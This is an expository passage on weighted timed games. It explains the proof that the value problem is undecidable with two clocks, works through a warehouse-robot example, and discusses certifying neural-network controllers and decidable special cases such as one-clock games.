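# The two-clock undecidability threshold for weighted timed games and the certification of learned controllers under time and resource limits

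## Timed games, learned controllers and three questions a certificate can answer

A weighted timed game is a mathematical model of a controller that must reach a goal under real-time constraints and with a low total weight, such as energy use, while its environment works against it. The model grew out of timed automata, which Alur and Dill introduced in the early 1990s to check real-time systems by computer. Other researchers then added an opponent and, in the early 2000s, weights. The games are used to schedule tasks, design controllers automatically and analyze systems that have to save energy.

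The main quantity of interest in such a game is the lowest cost that the controller can guarantee. With a single clock, an algorithm can always compute it. *The Value Problem for Weighted Timed Games with Two Clocks is Undecidable* (Guilmant, Ouaknine and Vialard, 2025) proves that no algorithm can do so for every game with two or more clocks. The result matters to anyone who wants to certify a controller, which means proving, in a way others can check, that it meets a stated requirement. Engineers now often obtain controllers by training neural networks, and an inspector can learn very little about a network's worst case by reading its weights.

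### A warehouse robot with two clocks

A battery-powered robot has to bring a parcel to a hatch. Clock x measures the minutes since the order arrived, to track the delivery deadline. Clock y measures the minutes since the robot last left its charger. In this theory, a clock is a real-valued variable that grows at the rate of time, cannot pause, and drops to zero whenever a transition resets it.

The robot is always in one of finitely many locations and moves between them by transitions. A transition may have a guard, a condition that compares clocks with whole numbers, such as x ≤ 2. The robot can take the transition only while the guard holds. Locations, clocks, guards and resets together make a timed automaton. A weighted timed automaton also has costs, which for the robot are amounts of energy: each location has a rate (the cost per minute spent there), and each transition has a fixed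 cost.

| Location | Who decides | Energy per minute | Ways out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | robot | 5 | to the junction, if x ≤ 2; resets y |
| Junction | traffic | 0 | to the ramp or the level aisle, if y = 0 |
| Ramp | robot | 10 | to the hatch, if x = 2 and y ≤ 2; costs 1 |
| Level aisle | robot | 1 | to the hatch, if x = 2 and y ≤ 2; costs 7 |
| Hatch | (goal) | | |

The hatch opens exactly two minutes after the order. Until then the robot can stay in its dock, where the charger loses 5 units a minute as heat, or it can leave early and queue. Other traffic determines where it queues. On the ramp, its motor uses a lot of energy holding the load against the slope. Waiting in the level aisle uses little energy, but the aisle ends at a lift that takes 7 units. The robot resets y when it leaves the dock, so the guard y = 0 at the junction forces the choice between ramp and aisle to happen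 at once. The condition y ≤ 2 represents the battery's range. It always holds on a trip this short, but would begin to limit the robot if it made several deliveries on one charge.

Guilmant and colleagues remark that two clocks suffice for most practical timing constraints. Their example, a deadline plus a cooldown, is close to the robot's pair.

The weights and time limits in the table come from a small game in *On the Value Problem in Weighted Timed Games* (Bouyer, Jaziri and Markey, 2015), with the warehouse and the battery condition added. The paper stresses that guards may refer to clocks but never to the accumulated cost, so energy use is recorded but doesn't affect what the robot can do next. Researchers chose this restriction because if guards can test variables that run at varying speeds, even the question of whether a system can reach a given location becomes undecidable. Clocks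 that can stop and restart are enough to make it so. A robot that halts when its battery runs flat therefore needs a different model.

### The best cost the robot can guarantee

A weighted timed game divides the locations between two players, Min and Max. Min represents the controller and tries to reach a goal location with as little total weight as possible. Max represents the environment and tries to keep Min from the goal or, failing that, to make the total weight as large as possible. In the table, "robot" means Min and "traffic" means Max.

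Vialard and Ouaknine (2026), in *Approximating the Value of Time-Bounded Weighted Timed Games*, give the standard definitions. A configuration is a location ℓ together with the current value of every clock. In each step the player who owns ℓ chooses a delay δ ≥ 0 and a transition t whose guard holds after that delay, and the step costs

δ · w(ℓ) + w(t),

where w(ℓ) is the rate of the location and w(t) the fixed cost of the transition. The cost of a play is the sum over its steps. A play that never reaches a goal costs +∞. A strategy is a rule that looks at the whole history of the play so far and returns a delay and a transition. Once both players have fixed their strategies, σ_Min and σ_Max, exactly one play results. The value of the game is

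Val = inf over σ_Min of ( sup over σ_Max of cost(σ_Min, σ_Max) ).

The supremum is the worst-case cost the environment can cause against a given controller, and the infimum is the greatest lower bound of these costs over all controllers. In games where each location belongs to one player, swapping the infimum and the supremum gives the same number, so it does not matter which player commits to a strategy first.

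If the robot leaves the dock at minute t, the ramp brings the total to 5t + 10(2 − t) + 1 = 21 − 5t, and the level aisle brings it to 5t + (2 − t) + 7 = 9 + 4t. Max picks whichever is larger. Leaving later lowers the ramp total and raises the aisle total. The two are equal at t = 4/3, so the value of the game is 14⅓.

Bouyer-Decitre's *On the optimal reachability problem in weighted timed automata and games* works out the same example with a helpful environment and gets an optimal value of 9. The robot leaves at once, queues in the level aisle and waits there for two minutes. The adversary therefore adds 5⅓ units to the robot's total and moves the best departure time from 0, a whole number, to a fraction.

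### Approaching a cost without ever reaching it

The value is an infimum, and some games have no strategy that achieves it. Suppose a robot stands in front of an open hatch with x = 0, idling costs 1 unit a minute, and the only transition to the goal has the guard x > 0. The robot must wait, but the wait can be arbitrarily short, and a wait of a thousandth of a minute costs only 0.001. The value is therefore 0, although every strategy costs more than 0.

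The value problem is to decide, for a given game and threshold c, whether the value is at most c. The existence problem is to decide whether Min has a single strategy whose cost is at most c against every play by Max. For the game at the open hatch with c = 0, the answer to the value problem is yes and the answer to the existence problem is no. The reverse cannot happen, because a strategy that guarantees a cost of at most c shows that the value is at most c. Vialard (2025), in *Deciding the Value of Two-Clock Almost Non-Zeno Weighted Timed Games*, warns against confusing the two problems and opens with a game for which the answers differ in this way.

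With a strict threshold, Min can win even when the game's value equals the threshold. Bouyer and colleagues describe a game in which Max first delays for some time strictly between 0 and 1 minute, and Min must then wait for a positive time, all at a rate of 1. If Max delays for 1 − ε, Min can wait for ε/2, which makes the total 1 − ε/2. Min can therefore keep the total strictly below 1 in every play, but Max can push it as close to 1 as desired, so the value is 1.

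This kind of difference is harmless to an engineer, because a tiny margin in the budget removes it, but it left a gap in the theory. Before 2015, the known impossibility results concerned the existence problem, while the known algorithms computed values. Bouyer and colleagues pointed out that an undecidable existence problem does not make the value problem undecidable. The two-clock theorem covers both the existence problem and the value problem.

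### Regions, and why time alone causes no trouble

Clocks take infinitely many values, so it is not obvious that a computer can analyse even a plain timed automaton. Alur and Dill solved this problem by dividing the space of clock values into finitely many pieces, called regions. They cut the space wherever a clock, or the difference between two clocks, equals a whole number, up to the largest number in any guard. Beyond that number, a clock's exact value does not affect any guard. A region records which whole number each clock equals, or which two it lies between, and the order of the clocks' fractional parts.

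With two clocks that both read less than one minute there are six regions:

- x = y = 0
- x = 0 < y
- y = 0 < x
- 0 < x = y
- 0 < x < y
- 0 < y < x

The readings (x, y) = (0.6, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.1) both lie in the last of these regions. They satisfy the same guards. As time passes, x reaches 1 before y does in both cases, so both enter the same next region. Any sequence of transitions possible from one reading is possible from the other, with slightly different delays. A search through finitely many pairs of location and region can therefore determine whether a timed automaton can reach a given location. This problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that an algorithm can solve it using memory polynomial in the size of the automaton, and that it is as hard as any other problem solvable in polynomial memory.

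Regions still work when there is an opponent, provided there are no weights. *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (Larsen and Zimmermann, 2025) illustrates such a game with a box on a conveyor belt. The box passes a drill, a paint station and a piston, and spends between 8 and 10 seconds at each. The controller cannot influence when the box moves on, and must fire the piston while the box is in front of it and at no other time. Asarin, Maler, Pnueli and Sifakis proved that an algorithm can decide whether a winning strategy exists in any game of this type, with any number of clocks, and that whenever Min can win, it can do so by looking only at the current location and clock values. Deciding whether Min can force the play to a goal is EXPTIME-complete, so an algorithm can do it in exponential time but none can in polynomial time. Despite this worst case, software such as UPPAAL Tiga solves such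 games in practice.

Even the earliest arrival time that Min can guarantee is computable for any number of clocks, according to Bouyer-Decitre. Time is a cost with rate 1 in every location, so the obstacle must lie in rates that differ between locations. An algorithm can also decide whether the value is infinite. As Vialard notes, a value of +∞ means that Min cannot force the play to a goal, and that is a question about an unweighted game. In the warehouse, an algorithm can therefore determine whether the robot can guarantee delivery and how soon, but no algorithm can compute the guaranteed energy cost in general.

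The robot's game suggests part of the reason. Departures at minute 1.1 and minute 1.9 belong to the same region, yet the extra wait in the dock adds 4 units to the cost. Without an opponent, this loss of detail does not matter, because an optimal schedule can stay at the corners of regions or arbitrarily close to them, and the optimal cost is a whole number that a computer can find in polynomial memory. With an opponent, the best departure was at minute 4/3, strictly inside a region, so checking only the corners would miss it.

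### What "undecidable" means for a single game

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the correct answer on every input. The usual proof takes a problem known to be undecidable, most often the halting problem (whether a given program ever stops), and shows how to translate each of its inputs into an input of the new problem. An algorithm for the new problem would then solve the old one.

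Undecidability is a property of the whole class of inputs, so a particular input may still be solvable. The robot's game has two clocks and belongs to the undecidable class, but school algebra was enough to solve it. For any single game and threshold, the answer is either yes or no, so either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is correct. But no single method can work for all games. A tool that accepts arbitrary two-clock weighted games must, on some of them, run forever, give up or return a wrong answer. The theorem does not establish how often this would happen with games that describe real warehouses.

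Some undecidable problems are semi-decidable, meaning that a program can confirm every yes but not every no. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) gives a simple example. From one known starting state, a program computes the successive states of a neural controller and the system it steers, and compares each with a set of bad states. The search will detect if the system ever enters the bad set, but otherwise it runs forever without a verdict. A certifier wants to confirm that the system never enters the bad set, which this search cannot do.

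### A neural network in the loop

A learned controller here is a strategy produced by training, usually a neural network. A standard network is a sequence of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum z. In a ReLU ("rectified linear unit") network, that function is max{z, 0}, or in some neurons z itself. Because max{z, 0} is constant for z ≤ 0 and linear for z ≥ 0, the whole network computes a piecewise affine map, which is linear plus a constant on each of finitely many polyhedral pieces.

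The robot's decision in the dock needs only one neuron. With the clock x as input, a weight of −1 and a bias of 4/3, the neuron outputs max{4/3 − x, 0}, which is the waiting time that achieves the value. Training is unlikely to reach a bias of exactly 4/3. If it ends with a bias of 1.3, the robot leaves slightly early.

The controller does not act alone. Schilling and Zimmermann write N for the network and P for the plant, meaning the system under control. If s is the state of the plant, then each round consists of two steps:

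u_k = N(s_{k−1}) and s_k = P(s_{k−1}, u_k).

In the closed loop, the network reads the state and issues a command, the plant moves to a new state, and the network reads that new state. For the robot, the state contains the location, both clocks and the energy spent so far, and P has one more input, the traffic's choice. Because the network's commands affect its later inputs, even a small and well-understood network can produce complicated long-run behaviour. This is how undecidability arises for neural controllers, with or without a weighted game.

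### Three questions

The worst-case cost of a controller σ, written cost(σ), is the supremum of its cost over everything Max can do, and B is the energy budget. A buyer, a regulator or the robot's designer might ask for a certificate that answers any of three questions.

1. Does this controller always stay within budget? (Is cost(σ) ≤ B?)
2. Could any controller stay within budget? (Is there a σ with cost(σ) ≤ B or, in the version with infimum, is Val ≤ B?)
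3. How far is this controller from the best possible one? (How large is cost(σ) − Val?)

The trained robot leaves at minute 1.3. It uses 14.5 units if the traffic sends it to the ramp and 14.2 if it goes to the level aisle. Its worst case is 14.5, so it passes question 1 with a budget of 15 and fails with a budget of 14.4. Trial runs could easily mislead, because a tester who saw only the level aisle would record 14.2 every time, which is lower than any controller can guarantee.

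When a controller fails, the answer to question 2 shows whether the budget can be met at all. With B = 14.4, more training might help, since leaving at 4/3 guarantees 14⅓. With B = 14, no amount of training will help. A negative answer rules out networks of every size, because the infimum ranges over all strategies. A positive answer does not guarantee that a network can meet the budget, because the strategy that meets it may use the entire history of the play and waiting times of unlimited precision. A network that receives only the present state as input may be unable to imitate such a strategy.

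The difference in question 3 is the optimality gap, which for the trained robot is 14.5 − 14⅓, or one sixth of a unit. Busatto-Gaston, Monmege and Reynier note that adding weights to timed games makes it possible to measure the quality of controllers in this way. The two-clock theorem is about Val, which appears in questions 2 and 3 but not in question 1. A controller can do well on question 1 and badly on question 3. For example, a robot that leaves its dock the moment the order arrives never uses more than 21 units, which is within a budget of 25, but its gap is 6⅔.

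## How two clocks make the best guaranteed cost uncomputable

Researchers have known since 2005 that weighted timed games become undecidable once they have enough clocks, but they did not know how many were enough. Twenty years later, the two-clock theorem showed that two are.

### From five clocks to two

Thomas Brihaye, Véronique Bruyère and Jean-François Raskin first proved undecidability in 2005, for games with five clocks. Bouyer, Brihaye and Markey reduced the number to three in *Improved Undecidability Results on Weighted Timed Automata* (2006). Both results concern the existence problem, not the value problem.

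Both proofs translate the halting problem into a game. Min has to run a program by waiting for exactly the right lengths of time, while Max may interrupt to check a wait. In the 2006 game, play costs 3 if Min waits correctly and more than 3 if Max catches a wrong wait. Min therefore has a strategy that guarantees a cost of at most 3 exactly when the program halts.

This argument does not carry over to the value problem. Min might be able to cheat at a cost of 3.1, 3.01, 3.001 and so on, which would make the value 3 even for a program that never stops. A proof about the value has to show that cheating always adds at least some fixed amount to the cost. In 2015 Bouyer and colleagues did this by adding a step counter and letting Min leave the game at any time for an extra cost that shrinks as the counter grows. They also showed that the earlier Min takes a wrong branch in the program, the larger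 the penalty Max can impose. In their game the value is 3 if the program never stops and more than 3 if it does.

According to the European Association for Theoretical Computer Science's prize citation, EATCS's *Best ETAPS Paper Award 2026* (2026), the value problem was shown to be undecidable with three clocks in 2015 and decidable with one clock in 2022, while the two-clock case was a long-standing open problem. Earlier work on two clocks had settled only the existence problem, and only for games in which weights may be negative. Bouyer and colleagues had reported in 2006 that they could not reduce the number of clocks to two, even when they tried to encode all the program's data in a single clock reading.

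Guilmant and colleagues closed the gap with a proof they circulated in 2025 and published at the FoSSaCS conference in 2026. The proof settles both problems without using negative weights, and it starts from the kind of packing that had failed in 2006.

### A program with two counters

The program in these proofs is a two-counter machine. It has finitely many states and two counters, c and d, which hold whole numbers from 0 upwards. Each state except the halting state carries one instruction, of one of two kinds:

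- Add 1 to a counter and go to a given state.
- Look at a counter. If it is 0, go to one given state. Otherwise subtract 1 from it and go to another.

The machine starts with both counters at 0 and stops when it reaches its halting state. It is deterministic, so it has only one possible run. The two counters have no upper limit, so a suitable program can store any amount of data in them. Marvin Minsky's 1967 textbook on computation contains a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every two-counter machine, whether it halts.

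A very small machine illustrates the construction. In state A it adds 1 to the counter c and goes to state B. In state B it halts if c is 0, and otherwise subtracts 1 from c and stays in B. The run takes three steps. The first raises c from 0 to 1, the second lowers it back to 0, and in the third the machine finds that c is 0 and halts. If the machine instead returned to A when c is 0 in state B, it would never halt.

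For every two-counter machine, Guilmant and colleagues describe a game with two clocks, x and y. Each state of the machine becomes a location that belongs to Min and costs 30 per minute. Min carries out an instruction by waiting there for a precise length of time. After each wait, Max can let the game go on or end it with a check. Ending the game brings Max a total cost of exactly 64 if Min has made no mistake, but Max can get more if Min has made one.

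### Both counters in one clock reading

When Min arrives in one of these locations after n steps, honest play gives the clocks the readings

x = 1 − 1/(2^c · 3^d · 5^n) and y = 0.

A whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so the value of x determines c, d and n. For example, when c = 1, d = 0 and n = 1, x is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9, and no other values of c, d and n give 0.9.

All the information is in the time left until x reaches 1, which is s = 1 − x. Adding 1 to c multiplies the denominator of s by 2, and completing a step multiplies it by 5, so s has to shrink to a tenth of its size. Time is the only thing that moves a clock forward. Min therefore has to wait for the other nine tenths, that is, for (9/10)(1 − x) minutes. The same calculation gives the correct wait for every instruction:

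| Instruction | New value of 1 − x | Correct wait |
|---|---|---|
| add 1 to c | 1/10 of the old | 9/10 of 1 − x |
| add 1 to d | 1/15 of the old | 14/15 of 1 − x |
| subtract 1 from c | 2/5 of the old | 3/5 of 1 − x |
| subtract 1 from d | 3/5 of the old | 2/5 of 1 − x |
| counter is 0, change nothing | 1/5 of the old | 4/5 of 1 − x |

Without the factor 5^n, subtracting 1 from c would double s, and x would have to decrease. Because 5 is larger than both 2 and 3, the factor makes s shrink even when a counter goes down, so Min can carry out every instruction by waiting. The factor also moves x closer to 1 at every step. Given the price of leaving the game, described below, this gives Min a reason to continue the simulation.

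For the small machine, honest play looks like this:

| Steps done | State | c | Clock x on arrival | Next wait (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | B | 1 | 0.9 | 0.06 |
| 2 | B | 0 | 0.96 | 0.032 |
| 3 | halt | 0 | 0.992 | |

In state A, 1 minute is left, and Min waits nine tenths of it. In state B, 0.1 minutes are left. Since c is 1, Min has to subtract 1 from c, and does so by waiting three fifths of the remaining time. Now 0.04 minutes are left and c is 0, so Min waits four fifths of that time and reaches the halting state with x = 0.992, which is 1 − 1/125, the correct code for c = 0, d = 0 and n = 3.

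### Making errors in timing expensive

Nothing so far stops Min from waiting for some other length of time. A guard cannot enforce the right wait, because guards only compare clocks with whole numbers and so cannot express "the wait was nine tenths of 1 − x". Costs can express this ratio, since a wait at rate 3 adds a tenth of the cost of the same wait at rate 30. But guards cannot test the accumulated cost. Only a player who cares about the cost can react to it, and in this construction that player is Max.

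Suppose Min arrives with x = a and y = 0, has to add 1 to c, and waits for b minutes. The clocks then read x = a + b and y = b. Two clocks are enough for the check because y is the length of the wait and x − y is the old reading a. The cost so far is 30(a + b), since every minute has cost 30.

The game now moves to a location that Max controls, where waiting costs nothing. Max can accept the wait, which resets y and takes the game to the next state of the machine, or take one of two routes that end the game. For an instruction that adds 1 to c, these two routes are as follows, with guards and rates from a July 2025 version of the paper by Guilmant and colleagues and fixed costs from the final version.

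The route against short waits costs 60 per minute until x = 1, then 3 per minute until y = 1, and then a fixed 31. The first stretch lasts 1 − a − b minutes and the second lasts a minutes. If Max takes this route at once, the total cost of the game is

30(a + b) + 60(1 − a − b) + 3a + 31 = 91 − 27a − 30b.

The route against long waits costs nothing until y = 1, then 3 per minute until x = 2, and then a fixed 34. When y reaches 1, x is at 1 + a, so the stretch at rate 3 lasts 1 − a minutes. The total is

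30(a + b) + 3(1 − a) + 34 = 37 + 27a + 30b.

The two totals always add up to 128. When one is below 64, the other is above it by the same amount. Write e = b − (9/10)(1 − a) for Min's timing error. Then the totals are 64 − 30e and 64 + 30e. Max picks the larger, which is

64 + 30 · |b − (9/10)(1 − a)|.

If Min waits for the correct time, both routes cost exactly 64. A wait that is too short or too long raises Min's cost by thirty times the error. In state A of the small machine, the correct wait is 0.9 minutes. If Min waits for 0.91, the totals are 63.7 and 64.3. If Min waits for 0.89, the totals are swapped, so Max gets 64.3 in both cases.

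For the other instructions, only two numbers change. The rate 3 becomes 30 times the factor by which 1 − x should be multiplied, which gives 2, 12, 18 or 6, and the fixed 31 becomes 34 minus the new rate. The definition of the games requires whole numbers, and 30 is the smallest rate that makes all of these whole.

The technique of offering Max two routes predates the two-clock proof. In 2006, Bouyer and colleagues checked whether one clock's value was twice another's (y = 2x) by letting the environment choose between a total of 2 + 2x + (1 − y) and a total of 1 + 2(1 − x) + y. The two totals add up to 6, so one exceeds 3 unless y = 2x, when both equal 3. Their construction kept the two counters in separate clocks and needed a third clock to receive each new value.

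This works only because an opponent chooses the route. The opponent takes the larger of the two sums, which turns the cost into a test of whether they are equal. If Min could choose, the smaller sum, 64 − 30|e|, would count, and a less accurate simulation would lower the cost. This is consistent with the optimal cost being computable when the environment is helpful or absent.

Max also gains nothing by causing an error and then punishing Min for it. Before accepting a wait, Max can stay in the free location for ε minutes, which moves x past the correct reading. Those minutes cost nothing, but x advances as if they had cost 30 each, so every later total is 30ε lower than it would have been. Min aims the next wait at the correct new reading, and Max can then gain at most 18ε by punishing the leftover error. If Max waits so long that x passes even the next correct reading, Min leaves the game,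 and the reduction in the total is greater than the cost of leaving.

### Checking a claim that a counter is zero

Even if Min waits precisely, Min could still take the wrong branch. In state B of the small machine, Min might claim that c is 0 when it is 1. When the machine branches, Min has to choose at once, and Max can challenge the choice before Min waits.

If Max challenges a claim that c = 0, Min must multiply s up to 1 using only 3 and 5. If the claim is true, s = 1/(3^d · 5^n), so d multiplications by 3 and n by 5 give exactly 1. If it is false, s contains a factor of 1/2, so multiplying by 3 and 5 can never give 1.

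Waiting can multiply a stored value as well as shrink it, but the value must first move from x to y. The game stays in a location with rate 60 until x = 1, which takes s minutes, and then x is reset to 0. Since y was 0 at the start, it now reads s. The cost so far is 30(1 − s) + 60s = 30(1 + s). To multiply y by 3, Min waits for twice its current reading at a cost of 30 per minute, and to multiply it by 5, Min waits for four times that reading. During the wait, x equals the time waited and y − x equals the earlier reading of y.

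After each of these waits Max can again end the game by one of two routes. Let r be the old reading of y, b the wait and k the number by which Min should have multiplied. One route costs 31 per minute until y = 1, then k per minute until x = 1, and then a fixed 3. The other costs 29 per minute until y = 1, nothing until x = 1, k per minute until y = 2, and then a fixed 5 − k. Their totals are

64 − (b − (k − 1)r) and 64 + (b − (k − 1)r).

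Max gets 64 plus the size of the error. If Max accepts the wait instead, x drops to 0 and Min can multiply again. Once y is exactly 1, Min can go to the goal for a fixed cost of 4.

After two steps of the small machine, c really is 0, s is 0.04 and the cost is 28.8. If Max challenges the claim, the change of clocks takes 0.04 minutes and raises the cost to 31.2. Min then waits 0.16 minutes, bringing y to 0.2 and the cost to 36, and another 0.8 minutes, bringing y to 1 and the cost to 60. Adding the final 4 brings the total cost to 64, so Max gains nothing from the challenge.

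One step earlier, c is 1 and s is 0.1. If Min claims that c is 0 here, no series of correct multiplications reaches 1. Two multiplications by 3 come closest, giving 0.9. Min can spread the error over both waits, so that y goes from 0.1 to 0.325 instead of 0.3, and then from 0.325 to 1 instead of 0.975. Each wait is 0.025 minutes too long, and Max can end the game at 64.025.

Guilmant and colleagues prove a general lower bound for this penalty. Max can always secure at least 64 + μ, where μ is the distance from s to the nearest number of the form 1/(3^d · 5^n). For s = 0.1 that number is 1/9, so μ is 1/90, or about 0.011. Suppose Min reached 1 with every error smaller than μ. Working backwards from 1 undoes each multiplication by dividing by 3 or 5, which also divides the errors collected so far. The errors then add up to less than μ, so s would lie closer than μ to a number of the permitted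 form, which contradicts the definition of μ. If Min never reaches 1, the play never ends and costs +∞.

The check for the opposite claim, that c is not 0, works the same way, except that Min must first multiply by 2 once and may then multiply by 2, 3 and 5 as often as needed. For claims about d, 2 and 3 swap roles. The check also has an early exit for readings close to 1, which protects Min from errors that Max has introduced. With this exit, Min can keep the total to at most 64 + 5μ, less any discount from Max's waiting.

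### The price of leaving, and the two possible values

If the machine runs forever and Max never ends the game, Min needs some way to reach the goal. Every state of the machine, including the halting state, therefore has an exit. It costs 31 per minute until x = 1 and then a fixed 34. If Max has not waited, the total is

30x + 31(1 − x) + 34 = 65 − x.

For the small machine, leaving at once costs 65. Leaving after one step costs 64.1, after two steps 64.04, and after three steps 64.008. The longer the honest simulation, the closer x is to 1 and the total to 64, so the value of the game depends on how long Min can continue the simulation.

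**If the machine never halts, the value is at most 64.** Min simulates the machine honestly for as many steps as it likes and then leaves. If Max punishes Min while Min is being honest, Max gets no more than 64. In the variant of the small machine that returns to A, every round of three steps divides 1 − x by 125, so after two rounds the exit costs 64.000064. For any whole number N, Min can continue until 1 − x is at most 1/30^N, which guarantees a total of at most 64 + 1/30^N. Since N can be arbitrarily large, the infimum over these strategies is at most 64.

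But no single strategy reaches 64. If Min plays honestly, it pays slightly more than 64 by leaving after finitely many steps and +∞ by never leaving. If Min deviates, Max can punish it with a cost above 64. So with a threshold of 64, the answer to the existence problem for this game is no, whether or not the machine halts. Guilmant and colleagues prove separately that the existence problem is undecidable for two clocks.

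**If the machine halts within N steps, the value is at least 64 + 11/(12 · 30^(5N)).** The halting state offers only the exit, so an honest Min can't bring x any closer to 1. To do better, Min has to cheat, and the proof has to find a lower limit for what cheating costs. It gives Max three rules:

- Never wait before accepting.
- Challenge every false claim about a counter.
- Punish a timing error if it is 1/30^(5N+1) minutes or more, and ignore smaller ones.

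Small errors in x can be ignored because they do not build up. Each step multiplies 1 − x, and with it any existing error in x, by at most 3/5, and adds a new error below 1/30^(5N+1). The accumulated error therefore never exceeds 5/2 times that limit, which equals 1/(12 · 30^(5N)). This is too small to turn the code of one pair of counter values into the code of another, so the true counter values can be read from x as long as Max does not punish.

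Min then has three ways to end up with a total, and all of them are too expensive:

- Leaving within the N steps costs at least 64 + 1/5^(2N) minus the accumulated error, because the denominator 2^c · 3^d · 5^n cannot exceed 5^(2N) in so few steps.
- A timing error large enough for Max to punish costs thirty times its size, which makes at least 64 + 1/30^(5N).
- A false claim about a counter costs at least the distance between the true value of s and the nearest permitted number. The fractions that matter are multiples of 1/30^(5N), so two different ones are at least that far apart. Subtracting the accumulated error leaves eleven twelfths of 1/30^(5N).

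The false claim gives the smallest of the three bounds, and this is where the 11/12 in the theorem comes from.

The bound is very conservative. For N = 3 it is about 6 · 10⁻²³, although an honest exit from the small machine costs 0.008 more than 64. The bound is this small because it has to hold for every machine that halts within three steps and for every way of cheating. The proof only requires it to be greater than 0.

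An algorithm for the value problem with two clocks would therefore solve the halting problem, because one could mechanically build the machine's game and use the algorithm to check whether the game's value is at most 64. The halting problem is undecidable, so no such algorithm exists. No algorithm can compute the value exactly either, since comparing the result with 64 would also solve the halting problem.

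Computing the value to a few decimal places would not help, because the gap shrinks extremely fast as N grows and nobody knows N in advance. For the same reason, the proof does not rule out algorithms that approximate the value to within a chosen error.

### Small numbers and a few minutes of time

The proof uses games with simple weights and guards. All weights are whole numbers from 0 to 60, so no location or transition reduces the accumulated cost. The result therefore applies to quantities that can only accumulate, such as energy drawn from a battery that does not recharge along the way. The guards compare clocks only with 0, 1 and 2. A longer program adds locations to the game but does not require larger weights or guard constants.

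The games are also short. During the simulation, x never resets and never passes 1, so any number of program steps fits into a single minute. Min fits in more steps by waiting for smaller and smaller fractions of the time left. The checks add a little time, but the clock readings in the guards imply that even the longest, a challenge to a claim about a counter, ends within three minutes of the start of the game.

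Guilmant and colleagues find the time bound noteworthy because many undecidable problems about real-time systems become decidable once every run has to fit into a fixed period. Here the bound does not help, because it limits how long a play lasts but not how many steps it contains or how finely Min can divide the time. It does help with approximation. Vialard and Ouaknine have since shown that an algorithm can compute the value of games with a time bound to within any chosen error.

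## One clock, costly cycles and other restrictions that restore an algorithm

The two-clock theorem shows that no algorithm can solve every two-clock game, but many games belong to smaller classes for which an algorithm exists. Most of these algorithms build on value iteration.

### Value iteration

Value iteration computes the best cost Min can guarantee if the play has to reach the goal within k moves, first for k = 0, then for k = 1, and so on. Write opt_k(ℓ, ν) for this cost when play starts in location ℓ with clock readings ν. In a goal location it is always 0. Everywhere else opt_0 is +∞, because nobody reaches the goal in zero moves. If ℓ belongs to Min, the next round computes

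opt_{k+1}(ℓ, ν) = inf over δ and t of ( δ · w(ℓ) + w(t) + opt_k(ℓ′, ν′) ),

where (ℓ′, ν′) is the configuration that delay δ and transition t lead to. If ℓ belongs to Max, a supremum replaces the infimum. Extra moves never hurt Min, so the results can only fall as k grows. Once a round changes nothing, no later round will, and the procedure has found the value.

The warehouse robot's game is small enough to work by hand, and it turns out to need only clock x. Waiting at the junction is free, while the ramp and the aisle both charge by the minute, so Max would leave the junction at once even without the guard y = 0. The guard y ≤ 2 always holds. Without y, the rounds look like this, with each entry giving the cost still to come when the clock reads x:

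| Moves allowed | Ramp | Level aisle | Junction | Dock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +∞ | +∞ | +∞ | +∞ |
| 1 | 21 − 10x | 9 − x | +∞ | +∞ |
| 2 | 21 − 10x | 9 − x | 21 − 10x up to x = 4/3, then 9 − x | +∞ |
| 3 | 21 − 10x | 9 − x | as above | 14⅓ − 5x up to x = 4/3, then 9 − x |

A fourth round changes nothing. The dock's entry at x = 0 is 14⅓, the value found earlier. The procedure has to store a function of the clock for each location, but each function is linear on finitely many pieces, so a computer can store it exactly.

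The robot's game has no cycles. In such a game, value iteration stops once k reaches the length of the longest path, however many clocks there are. In a game with cycles it may run forever, and on some two-clock games it does, since otherwise it would decide the value problem, which is undecidable for two clocks. The restrictions that restore an algorithm all limit what a player can gain by going round a cycle.

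### With one clock, a reset erases the past

When a transition resets the only clock, play continues from a known location with x = 0, whatever happened before. The accumulated cost may differ, but no guard can test it. The two-clock construction keeps information about earlier play in x by resetting only y during the simulation.

*Decidability of One-Clock Weighted Timed Games with Arbitrary Weights* (Monmege, Parreaux and Reynier, 2025) explains that if no weight is negative, Min never needs to take the same resetting transition twice. A cycle that ends with a reset returns the play to the same configuration without lowering the total weight. An algorithm can therefore count the resets and end the play with total weight +∞ if there are more of them than the game has resetting transitions. Between resets the clock only rises, so the algorithm can work backwards from the latest time to 0.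 Bouyer, Larsen, Markey and Rasmussen proved in 2006 that the value is computable in this case.

Later algorithms brought the running time down to exponential, with a factor of 12ⁿ for n locations. Fearnley, Ibsen-Jensen and Savani (2020), in *One-Clock Priced Timed Games are PSPACE-hard*, showed that a large improvement is unlikely. Their proof starts from a family of games in which x runs from 0 to 1 and never resets:

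- **Level 0** has the goal and a location where Max waits at rate 1 until x = 1. The second location is worth 1 − x.
- **Level 1** has one location for each player. Both players choose between the goal, for a fixed cost of ½, and Max's waiting location, for free. Min gets the smaller of ½ and 1 − x, and Max gets the larger.
- **Level 2** again has one location for each player. Both choose between Min's level-1 location, for ¼, and Max's level-1 location, for free.

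Waiting on levels 1 and 2 costs 1 per minute in Min's locations and nothing in Max's, so neither player gains by it. Min's function has two straight pieces at level 1 and four at level 2, where it stays at ¾ until x = ¼, falls to ½ at x = ½, stays there until x = ¾, and falls to ¼ at x = 1. Each further level halves the fixed cost and doubles the number of pieces, so a game with n levels above the bottom has functions with 2ⁿ pieces.

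This disproved a conjecture that the number of pieces grows only polynomially. Fearnley and colleagues encoded logical formulas in such functions to prove that computing the value is PSPACE-hard, even for one-clock games without cycles. A polynomial-time algorithm would therefore imply P = PSPACE, which hardly anyone expects. The controllers are complicated too. The ten-level game has only 22 locations, but a strategy that stays less than 1/1024 from the optimum from every starting time must change its decision at least 512 times within one minute.

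### Negative weights make repetition useful

A negative weight models a resource that the controller can gain as well as spend. Min may then benefit from repeating a cycle many times, as in an example from Monmege and colleagues. Min starts at x = 0 in a location where waiting is free. It can go to the goal at x = 1, which adds 1 to the total weight, or hand over to Max after t minutes. Max then either ends the game, which adds 1 − t, or sends Min back to the start with x = 0, which adds 2t − 1.

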